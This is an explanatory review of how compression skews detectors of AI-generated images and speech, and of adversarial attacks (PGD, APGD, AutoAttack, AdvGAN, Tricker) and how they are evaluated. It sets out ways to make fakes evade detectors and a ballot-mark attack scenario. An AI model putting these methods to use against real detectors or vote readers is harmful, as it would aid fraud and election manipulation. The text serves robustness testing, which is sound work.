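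Compression can change which kind of error a detector tends to make while hardly changing its accuracy. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 60 of 100 real images and 90 of 100 fakes, an accuracy of 75%. If compression makes all the images look more real, the detector might classify 95 real images and 60 fakes correctly. Accuracy rises to 77.5%, but the detector now misses 40 fakes instead of 10.

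In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) measure how compression shifts a detector's scores. The score shift is s(C(x)) − s(x), where s(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that image x is generated and C(x) is the compressed image. They average the shift separately over real and generated images. If compression only hides evidence, scores for real images rise towards 0.5 and scores for generated images fall towards it by a similar amount, so the two averages roughly cancel. If both sets of scores move in the same direction, the detector is treating compression itself as evidence.

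To demonstrate this, they trained three versions of one detector on matching sets of 800 real and 800 generated images. The first version saw both classes at random JPEG qualities. The second saw real images only at quality 80 and generated ones uncompressed, and the third had the reverse. Averaged over the test qualities, the shifts were:

| Training images | Shift for real images | Shift for generated images |
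|---|---|---|
| Both classes at random qualities | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

The usual robustness test compresses real and generated images to the same quality and reports accuracy. The second and third detectors gave very similar results on this test, although compression pushed one towards "real" and the other towards "generated". Among six published detectors, AIDE also had a shift that accuracy didn't reveal. JPEG compression moved its scores towards "real", but its average accuracy and AUC both rose on one pair of datasets.

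### Tests that compress only one class

Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, tested six detectors on face swaps, in which software puts one person's face onto another's photograph. They report compressing the fakes at qualities 95, 75, 50, 30 and 10, but not the real photographs, to imitate a fraudster who compresses a fake to get it past a detector.

At quality 75, compression lowered the detector SBI's AUC on fakes from the program SimSwap from 0.955 to 0.855, but raised MAT's from 0.797 to 0.881. On celebrity portraits altered by another program, Inswapper, MAT's AUC rose from 0.498, which is chance, to 0.833. Only the fakes were compressed, and they lost information as a result, so MAT must have been responding to the compression itself. Pirogov and Artemev also conclude that MAT and another detector, FF, whose scores also rose, were scoring all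 the compressed images as fakes because of the compression. On a website that compresses every upload, these detectors could well flag genuine photographs too.

A test set can have the same flaw unintentionally, because collections of real photographs usually contain JPEG files, while generators often save images in the lossless PNG format. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined 250 real and 250 generated images from one of its own test sets. All the real images shared one table of JPEG step sizes and all the generated ones shared another, so a program could separate the classes using the file headers alone. One detector had an AUC of 0.9961 on this set, but it is impossible to tell how much of that score came from signs of generation.

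Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found that this imbalance can also make compression look helpful. They studied a detector that passes an image through a generator's encoder and decoder and measures how much it changes, since generated images tend to change less. Compression to quality 50 raised the detector's AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. When they first saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95, the gain shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and nearly all of the remaining gain came from one old generator, BigGAN. When they repeated the original test with a different resizing rule, compression lowered the AUC from 0.735 to 0.693.

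Other researchers now make similar corrections. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses the generated images in one popular collection at quality 96, and *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves all its images with identical JPEG tables. This gives photographs and generated images the same final compression, but photographs that were already JPEGs still carry traces of their earlier compression. Ricker and colleagues avoided that problem in their main test by starting from uncompressed camera files.

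### Speech

*Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested ten detectors of synthetic speech on clean and damaged recordings. On clean audio, nine were at least 98.7% accurate and the tenth, RawNet2, reached 94.2%. The 18 kinds of damage included MP3, Opus (a codec common in internet calls) and four neural codecs, which use trained networks to compress sound.

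Most detectors remained accurate on noisy audio but were much less accurate on compressed audio, and neural codecs reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy fell even when an automatic measure of listening quality rated the sound as acceptable. Accuracy was also limited with Opus at 256 kilobits per second (kbps), which is high for speech, so a high bitrate does not guarantee that a detector will work. In a small test, a commercial detector from the speech company ElevenLabs missed six of ten synthetic clips processed with the neural codec AudioDec.

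These results can't show which class the errors came from, because Li and colleagues calculated accuracy at the threshold where the detector mistakes real clips for fake at the same rate as it misses fake ones. That rate is the equal error rate (EER), for which zero is perfect and 50% is chance. A detector in use keeps one threshold, so compression may cause far more errors on one class than on the other.

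Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured each codec's effect on real and fake speech separately by compressing both, then only the real speech, then only the fake speech. The codecs DAC and EnCodec at low bitrates caused the detector AASIST to make many errors when applied only to real speech, but few when applied only to fake speech. These codecs leave artefacts that resemble synthetic speech, perhaps because many speech generators use similar codecs to produce their sound. X-Codec had the opposite effect, mainly causing AASIST to miss fake speech. A bank that screened calls with AASIST would therefore reject genuine customers if their calls were compressed with DAC, and admit impostors if their calls were compressed with X-Codec.

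AASIST may have scored the fakes compressed with DAC as fake partly because of DAC's own artefacts, so the low error rate on those clips doesn't show that DAC preserved the evidence of forgery.

When Kim and colleagues compressed both real and fake clips with DAC at 0.5 kbps, an extremely low rate, the EER was 63.5% for AASIST, 45.9% for the smaller AASIST-L and 25.7% for RawNet2. AASIST did worse than chance because it tended to rate real clips as more likely to be fake than the fake ones. RawNet2 had the best score here but the weakest clean score in Li and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different datasets.

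### Training on compressed data

Training on compressed examples can teach a model to ignore compression artefacts and use evidence that survives them. The developer has to compress both classes in the same way, or the training will create the bias it was meant to remove, as it did in the second and third detectors of Ricker and colleagues. Their first detector, trained on images compressed at random qualities from 1 to 100, stayed accurate even when the real and generated test images had different qualities. It still performed poorly at quality 10, where its scores for both classes moved towards the middle, because training can't recover evidence that compression has erased.

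Li and colleagues further trained their most robust speech detector, Wave2Vec2BERT, on recordings altered by Opus, EnCodec, pitch shifts and speed changes. Accuracy improved most on compressed audio, but part of the gain came from training on Opus and EnCodec, which were also among the codecs in the test.

A detector that works at one compression quality may not work at another because it learns which traces survive at the settings used in training. A detector trained at quality 90 may depend on a fine pattern that quality 50 erases. Changing the codec also changes the artefacts. Ricker and colleagues tested six detectors and found that WebP, another common image format, affected three of them notably more than JPEG did. They suspect that the training data contained no WebP files.

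Kim and colleagues measured a trade-off between compression levels. They trained the codec and left the detectors unchanged, adding small trainable parts to DAC and adjusting them so that AASIST could still tell real speech from fake after compression. At 0.5 kbps, the EER fell from 63.5% to 13.7% for AASIST and from 25.7% to 13.2% for RawNet2, which was not used to train the codec. This helps only when whoever compresses the audio uses the modified codec.

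Their training concentrated on the lowest bitrates. When they weighted all bitrates equally instead, the average EER at higher bitrates fell from 3.24% to 2.91%, but the EER at the lowest bitrate rose by 5.62 points. The weighting therefore determined which users got the more accurate detector. To test whether training on compressed data generalizes, a tester should hold out some quality levels and at least one codec from training and report the results on them separately.

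## How does a PGD attack work, and when is it strong enough to count?

PGD repeats the one-step attack FGSM, correcting the input after each step to keep the total change within the budget. Both attacks use the gradient to approximate the allowed change that raises the model's loss the most.

### From one step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as a straight-line function near the original image. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the slopes of the loss for each pixel value, then

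L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each term contains only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, shifting each value by the full budget in the direction of its slope:

δ = ε · sign(g).

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

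In a deep network, the slopes change as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may be wrong a few levels later. PGD therefore takes a small step, recomputes the slopes and steps again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))),

where α is the step size, ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient at the current image and Π is the projection. The projection moves any pixel value that has left the range allowed by the budget back to the nearest permitted value.

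### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, a = 120 and b = 80, and a linear classifier computes the score 2a − b − 142. It labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The original image scores 18, so the classifier correctly labels it "cat".

The attacker has a budget of 8 and uses steps of 6. Lowering a and raising b both reduce the score, so every step subtracts 6 from a and adds 6 to b. Within this budget, a can range from 112 to 128 and b from 72 to 88.

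| Stage | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 80 | 18 |
| Random start | 122 | 77 | 25 |
| After step 1 | 116 | 83 | 7 |
| Step 2, before projection | 110 | 89 | −11 |
| Step 2, after projection | 112 | 88 | −6 |

After the second step, both pixels are outside the permitted range. Projection moves them back into it, and the classifier still predicts "dog". A third step would end at the same point.

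FGSM reaches (112, 88) in a single step, so PGD has no advantage here. PGD would have an advantage if the slope for b reversed once a fell below 118. FGSM would still raise b by the full eight levels, but PGD would start lowering b at its second step.

### Steps, starts and step size

The random start moves the attack away from the original image, where the gradient may be unhelpful. An attack from one start may get stuck, so testers also repeat it from other random starts. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starting points have worked well.

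The sign in the update makes every step the same size, however small the slope, which is useful because slopes can differ enormously between images. But the sign of zero is zero, so a pixel value whose slope is exactly zero doesn't move.

The steps also have to cover enough distance. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that starts at one end of its allowed range may need to move 16 levels to reach the other end. Seven steps of 2 cover only 14 levels, while 20 cover 40. But very large steps can jump back and forth past the most damaging point.

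Mądry and colleagues showed how much these settings matter using two networks they had trained on PGD examples. One classified CIFAR-10 images, and the other classified the handwritten digits in MNIST, a much easier dataset.

| Network and budget | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |
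| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3 |

Stopping at seven steps would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by at least four points. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They found that white-box attacks on ordinary photographs with a budget of 8/255 generally stopped improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one defence required a million. They see little reason to stop at 100 steps, since few realistic attackers could run 100 but not 1,000.

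In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) automated the choice of step size, so the tester only has to choose the number of steps. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

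### The choice of loss

Most PGD attacks maximise cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The model computes its probabilities by applying the softmax function to its logits, which are its scores for the labels. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero.

A defence can reduce gradients to zero without making the model more robust. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes it appear far more confident. Croce and Hein found a defended CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. When they divided its logits by a constant, PGD became much more effective.

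They also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_correct − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_correct is the correct label's logit, z_other is the highest logit among the other labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the ratio stays the same. The overconfident model had 81.30% clean accuracy and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy. A targeted version of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label at a time, reduced the model's accuracy to 41.16%.

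The differences are much smaller for models with useful gradients. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) tested a strong CIFAR-10 model with 100-step attacks. The model's accuracy was 70.28% with cross-entropy, 68.23% with DLR and 67.29% with targeted DLR, which took about seven times as long as the other two. An attack that started with cross-entropy and then switched to DLR, with some extra steps to stabilise the search, lowered accuracy to 67.44% in about the same time as the faster attacks.

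### Why the result is only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Running the model on the altered image can confirm that an attack succeeded, but a failed attack only shows that this search found no change that causes an error. If a model still classifies 60 of 100 images correctly after PGD, its true robust accuracy on those 100 images could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

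Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images to find out how much it misses. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find changes that raise the loss much further, although they accepted that nobody could be certain.

Later results for released versions of their models support the conjecture. Croce and Hein's combined attacks lowered the best previously reported accuracy from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST and from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10. But the conjecture doesn't hold for every model. Another defended CIFAR-10 model scored 89.48% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the targeted DLR loss.

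Doubling the number of steps might not have exposed that failure. If the gradient is zero, the steps don't change the image, and 200 steps give the same result as 100.

### Gradient masking and its signs

A model has gradient masking when its gradients are not useful for building adversarial examples, although such examples may still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways defences cause it. Some use operations such as rounding, which have no useful slope. Some add randomness, so the gradient changes every time the model runs. Others pass the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

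The paper also lists signs of masking, based on the fact that a more powerful attacker can do everything a weaker one can. For example, a many-step attack should never do worse than a one-step attack. If FGSM breaks images that PGD can't, then PGD has missed adversarial examples. Masking could cause this, but so could an oversized step or a programming error. Plotting the loss at every step helps distinguish these causes.

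A larger budget should never raise accuracy, because it permits every change that a smaller budget permits. If measured accuracy rises, the attack has failed on some images. Level accuracy is weaker evidence of a failed attack, since the images still classified correctly may need a much larger change.

A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack lowers accuracy further than a gradient-based white-box attack, the gradient-based search has missed some adversarial examples and needs improvement. The defence may still be effective. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, a black-box attack based on random search reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD reduced it only to 90.57%, but the model was still highly robust at that perturbation budget.

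High accuracy at a huge budget can prove that an attack has failed. With a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey rectangle. A deterministic model must give that rectangle a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can't get more than 10% of the images right. Any higher score means the attack has missed adversarial examples. However, this test doesn't measure how accurate the model would be under a good attack at 8/255.

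A defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined one such defence, which adds random noise inside a network. They trained networks with and without the noise on attacked images from 100 ImageNet classes, then tested them with ten-step PGD at a budget of 2/255. The network scored 65.44% without noise and 70.26% with it.

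The noise had made each gradient unreliable. When Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.70%. Under that attack it was nearly three points less accurate than the network without noise, although the defence had earlier seemed to add almost five points.

### Zero gradients in ballot readers

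Masking can also occur in models that have no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six models to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. These were standard research models, not copies of the software in real voting machines. There were two training sets, one with only clearly blank or filled bubbles and one that also included artificial borderline marks.

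The researchers ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clear examples, the limited precision of 32-bit arithmetic made the gradient exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images.

In one image of a mark, the logits for "marked" and "blank" were 49.218 and −48.582. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. This is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision, and it became zero. The model's probabilities were then exactly 1 and 0, the same as the correct answer, so the gradient of cross-entropy was also zero. A similar mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, and its probability of "blank", about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, was large enough to give a gradient.

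Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the numerator of the DLR formula, because the denominator requires at least three classes. With two classes, the numerator is the wrong label's logit minus the correct label's. It doesn't use softmax, so the extreme probabilities no longer matter. The table gives accuracy in per cent under APGD with each loss.

| Model and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
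|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear examples, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, clear examples, logit difference | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks, logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
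| VGG-16, with borderline marks, logit difference | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so if a model that can give both answers still scores 100%, the attack is too weak. Accuracy that rises with the budget is another sign of a weak attack, and it appears in two of the cross-entropy rows. Switching to the new loss removed both signs.

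Masking did not always inflate the score at small budgets. After the repair, the first ResNet-20 still classified every image correctly at 8/255, while the accuracy of the one trained with borderline marks fell from 30.4% to 0%. The signs revealed a faulty attack in both cases, but measuring how much the fault changed the score required a better attack.

In the same experiments, one model's accuracy stayed flat as the attack budget grew, even without gradient masking. This linear model, trained with borderline marks, scored about 50% at every budget from 4/255 to 32/255, whichever loss the attack used. Even the smallest budget made the model read every blank bubble as filled, but making it read filled bubbles as blank took a much larger change.

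*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) examined masking in models trained with differential privacy, a method for protecting training data. This predates the work of Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to observe masking in models without a defence. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general fix for rounding errors, which keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits according to the gap between the two highest. If the gap in the first ballot example were reduced to 1, the probabilities would be about 0.73 and 0.27, and the gradient would no longer vanish.

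Even high robust accuracy may not be enough in an election. Mahmood and colleagues describe a race that one candidate would win by 41.5% to 39.5%, with 12% of voters leaving it blank. The attacker prints a nearly invisible mark beside the losing candidate on every ballot, and the machine reads 10% of these marks as votes. If 30% of voters whose ballots then appear to contain two votes submit them anyway, the losing candidate wins by 40.7% to 40.2%.

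Printing considerably weakened the real attack on ResNet-20. At a budget of 16/255, the model misread every altered blank bubble in digital form but only 3.8% after printing and scanning. The linear model misread all of them in both tests. The attack didn't account for the printer or for the software that cleaned up the scans, so one that did might succeed more often.

### AutoAttack

No single attack is reliable against every defence. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks in a package called AutoAttack, whose settings the tester doesn't have to adjust.

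| Part | How it searches | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Moves away from the correct label | A strong version of ordinary PGD |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Tries nine wrong labels in turn | Works when overconfidence removes the cross-entropy gradient |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label | Does not depend on the loss, and can work despite some masking |
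| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps those that help | Needs only the model's scores, not its gradients |

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, because the other two broke some images that Square Attack did not.

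Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten points. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an earlier result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Randomised models need a different version of AutoAttack, which averages 20 gradients at each APGD step, omits FAB and judges each random change in Square Attack by its average effect over 20 runs. A tester who runs the standard version on a randomised defence may repeat the mistake that Popovic and colleagues exposed.

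AutoAttack became the usual test for new defences. RobustBench, the public ranking, adopted it at its launch in 2020, and Yu and colleagues still described it as the de facto standard in 2025. RobustBench's founders limited entries to models with no random components, no internal optimisation loop and gradients that are generally not zero. A classifier that compresses its input with ordinary JPEG doesn't meet the last condition, because JPEG's rounding step has zero gradient almost everywhere.

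For the models that do qualify, recent improvements to APGD have barely changed the results. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested four RobustBench models with targeted DLR combined with either the old untargeted DLR attack or their improved one. The results of the two combinations never differed by more than 0.08 points, so the new attack mainly saves time. This is some evidence that APGD finds most of the adversarial examples it can on these models, but little evidence about what a very different attack might find.

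### What a standard suite can miss

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. They chose its methods and settings using existing defences, and a new defence may interfere with the attacks in a new way. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to ask why a defence might stop an attack and then design an attack that avoids the problem.

All four parts of AutoAttack may fail against a classifier that rounds its input and adds random noise, even if adversarial examples are common. Rounding disables the three parts that use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use them, but the noise makes it hard to determine which of its changes helped. An attack designed for this model would average over the noise and use BPDA, which replaces the rounding with a smooth substitute when computing gradients.

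A more basic problem for detectors of AI-generated images is that they usually choose between two labels, while the targeted DLR loss requires at least four. A tester has to change the loss, as Mahmood and colleagues did, or leave out the part of AutoAttack that was most often the strongest on CIFAR-10.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer for a particular input. The proof is simple for the two-pixel classifier because a budget of ε can lower its score by at most ε × (2 + 1). A budget of 5 can lower the original score of 18 to no less than 3, so the answer must remain "cat" and there is no need to test any attacks. A budget of 8 can lower the score to −6, so no certificate exists.

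Deep networks are harder to certify. A verifier can calculate a range that must contain each layer's possible outputs, but this range is often wider than the true range. As a result, the verifier may fail to certify an image that no attacker could break.

A model's certified accuracy is the share of images it provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. This is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and its accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. For one MNIST model at a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of at least 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. No attack within that budget can push the model's accuracy on the 10,000 test images below 93.32%. The gap between the two figures is 64 images, which were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

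Few models have bounds this close together. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that most methods worked only on networks designed for certification, and that the best uncertified defences often appeared far more robust. A certificate also covers only the images checked and the kind of change assumed. For example, a proof for pixel changes of up to 8/255 doesn't apply if JPEG compression changes even one pixel by 9/255.

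## What does an attack by a trained network add?

PGD runs a new search for every image x to find the perturbation δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y). A learned attack trains a network G, searching for the weights θ that maximise the average of L(f(G(x)), y) over many images. Training takes a long time, but the trained network then alters each new image in a single pass, without running the model under attack.

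A trained attack uses one network for every image, so the change it makes to a particular image is rarely the most damaging one available. A perfect search on each image, with the same budget, would always do at least as well. PGD is not a perfect search, so a learned attack sometimes succeeds on images where PGD fails. Gradient masking can still affect a learned attack, because training the network usually requires gradients through the model being attacked.

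### AdvGAN

The best-known early learned attack is AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. It adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other to produce realistic images. The generator, g, takes an image x and outputs a change g(x), so the altered image is G(x) = x + g(x). The discriminator learns to tell altered images from untouched ones. The model under attack, f, stays fixed throughout.

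The generator's training minimises a sum of three losses:

L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge.

L_adv is low when f gives the altered image the label the attacker wants. L_GAN is low when the discriminator classifies altered images as untouched. L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖g(x)‖₂ − c), where ‖g(x)‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is zero for changes up to size c and grows beyond that. The constants α and β weight L_GAN and L_hinge.

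The hinge loss discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them, so Xiao and colleagues also applied a fixed limit in their tests. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, AdvGAN produced the chosen wrong label 98.3% of the time. Without the discriminator, the figure was 91.1%, so the discriminator improved the attack as well as the images' appearance. In 500 comparisons of ImageNet pictures, people judged the altered version more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

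AdvGAN also reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST model to 88.93%, while PGD reduced it only to 93.66%. This was a strong result, since AutoAttack later reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 88.50%. Much of AdvGAN's lead over PGD probably came from comparing it with a short PGD run, since Mądry and colleagues' longest PGD attack had reduced accuracy to 89.3%.

Most of the paper's other tests on defended models used a weaker threat model, in which Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on an undefended model and then tried its images on a defended one. AdvGAN beat both FGSM and a slower optimisation-based attack in 14 of 15 such transfer tests, but its success rate was only 5.6% to 29.5%. A generator trained against the defended models might have done much better.

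### Other uses of training in an attack

In some attacks, the trained network imitates the target or its defence instead of altering images. To attack a black-box target, Xiao and colleagues trained a copy to imitate its outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. With a copy trained once on ordinary images, the attack succeeded 10.3% and 13.3% of the time on two CIFAR-10 models. When they kept updating the copy on the generator's latest images, success rose to 78.5% and 81.8%. An attacker can also train a network to imitate a defence such as compression and run PGD through the imitation, but this is still a PGD attack, which needs a new search for every image.

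DASH, by Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), learns how to mix existing attacks. It runs ten attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on an image and takes a weighted average of the results. It then repeats the process on that average, usually for three stages. Training sets the weights, using a loss that rewards wrong answers and penalises visible change. On one defended CIFAR-100 model, DASH took 0.96 seconds per image, against 0.33 for AutoAttack, so it doesn't have the speed of a single-pass network. The learned weights also worked on other models, with average success rates of at least 96%. The ten attacks still use the new model's gradients, which makes this result less surprising.

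DASH fooled that CIFAR-100 model every time, while AutoAttack succeeded 82.56% of the time, but the two may not have had the same limit on how much they could change an image. Most of the ten attacks in DASH can change each pixel value by up to 7/255, and each stage starts from the previous stage's output. Unless the limit applies to the total change from the original image, three stages could change a value by up to 21/255. DASH's success rate rose from 72.85% with one stage to 100% with two. Nafi and colleagues suggest that a second stage helps the search escape poor solutions, but a larger total change could have the same effect.

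### A learned attack on image detectors

In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) tested a learned attack called Tricker. Its network takes a generated picture and outputs a version altered to make a detector classify it as real. Tricker has no discriminator, and its training penalises the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the mean squared change in pixel values.

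The test covered four detectors. GramNet examines texture, SPAI examines the frequency spectrum, and RINE and D3 use features from CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. The pictures came from five generators: BigGAN, VQDM, VAR and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Awad and colleagues trained a separate attack network for each of the 20 detector-generator pairs and tested it on pictures not used in its training.

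They compared Tricker with PGD and two other gradient-based attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG. Like PGD, these two search for changes to each image separately, but they combine gradients from a series of intermediate images to find changes that also work on other models. The table gives recall on the generated pictures, averaged over the 20 pairs.

| Attack | Budget | Fake-image recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
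| None | – | 90.36 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 2.9 |
| MIG | 16/255 | 1.56 |
| Tricker | Quality penalty only | 0.71 |
| MuMoDIG | 16/255 | 0.35 |

PGD's higher average comes from a single detector, RINE. PGD reduced recall to 0% on D3, GramNet and SPAI for every generator, so its average of 2.9% implies about 11.6% on RINE. The averages for Tricker and MuMoDIG imply recall on RINE of at most 2.8% and 1.4% respectively. Since MuMoDIG had the same budget as PGD, adversarial examples within 16/255 must have existed for nearly all the pictures tested on RINE, and PGD missed many of them. Running Tricker would have revealed this to a tester, but so would running a better gradient-based attack.

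### Are the budgets comparable?

Tricker has no fixed ε, so the comparison with PGD depends on how much it changed the pictures. Awad and colleagues give image-quality figures for Tricker, MIG and MuMoDIG. The RMSE, in levels out of 255, was:

| Detector | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 6.80 | 9.91 | 9.82 |
| GramNet | 6.38 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| RINE | 3.61 | 10.22 | 9.89 |
| SPAI | 6.16 | 6.91 | 1.71 |
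| Mean | 5.74 | 7.23 | 5.74 |

Tricker and MuMoDIG have the same mean, but Tricker changed the pictures much less than MuMoDIG when attacking RINE and about four times as much when attacking GramNet. On LPIPS, where lower is better, Tricker averaged 0.041, compared with 0.154 for MuMoDIG and 0.188 for MIG.

A low RMSE doesn't mean that Tricker stayed within 16/255. An attack that moved 1.3% of the values by 50 levels and left the rest alone would have an RMSE of about 5.7. Awad and colleagues' worst examples do have conspicuous local marks, such as ring patterns, a dark spot below a dog's nose and sand with a reddish tint, whereas MIG and MuMoDIG tended to roughen the whole picture. The 0.71% therefore shows that detectors fail on pictures that look much like the originals, but it isn't a recall figure for a budget of 16/255.

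A tester can keep a trained network's changes within a limit of 16 levels by clipping its output, which means moving any value that has changed by more than that back to the limit. *NODE-AdvGAN* (Xie, Wu and He, 2024) compares AdvGAN, with its changes clipped to 15/255, with I-FGSM, another name for the basic iterative method, on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN succeeded more often than I-FGSM on a VGG16 network (97.06% to 90.53%) but less often on a ResNet34 (86.87% to 91.81%). Its PSNR was more than 5 decibels lower on both networks, so it made larger changes within the same limit.

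Even so, the I-FGSM success rates look too low. With white-box access to a third undefended network, DenseNet121, the attack succeeded only 69.09% of the time. Dong and colleagues' version of the same attack reduced their undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to zero at about half the budget.

Enforcing a limit on changed pixels for every image can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) studies learned attacks that change only some of the pixels, with a target of 10%. Averaged over ten models the attacker could not access, a learned attack called GPG succeeded about 21% of the time, compared with 12.82% for a version of PGD that limits the number of changed pixels. But GPG met the target only roughly and only on average, and more than 60% of its images exceeded it. When Song and Jung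 counted those images as failures, GPG's success rate fell to 7.95%. After they changed the training to steer the average towards the target, GPG again outperformed the PGD version, even with the limit enforced on every image.

### When training pays for itself

The break-even point is the number of images at which training a network becomes cheaper than running the other attack on each image:

N = training time / (other attack's time per image − learned attack's time per image).

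For the detector D3, training took 292 seconds per pass through the training images and 32.8 passes on average, or about 9,578 seconds. MIG then needed 15.78 seconds per picture and Tricker 0.013, so

N = 9,578 / (15.78 − 0.013) ≈ 608 pictures.

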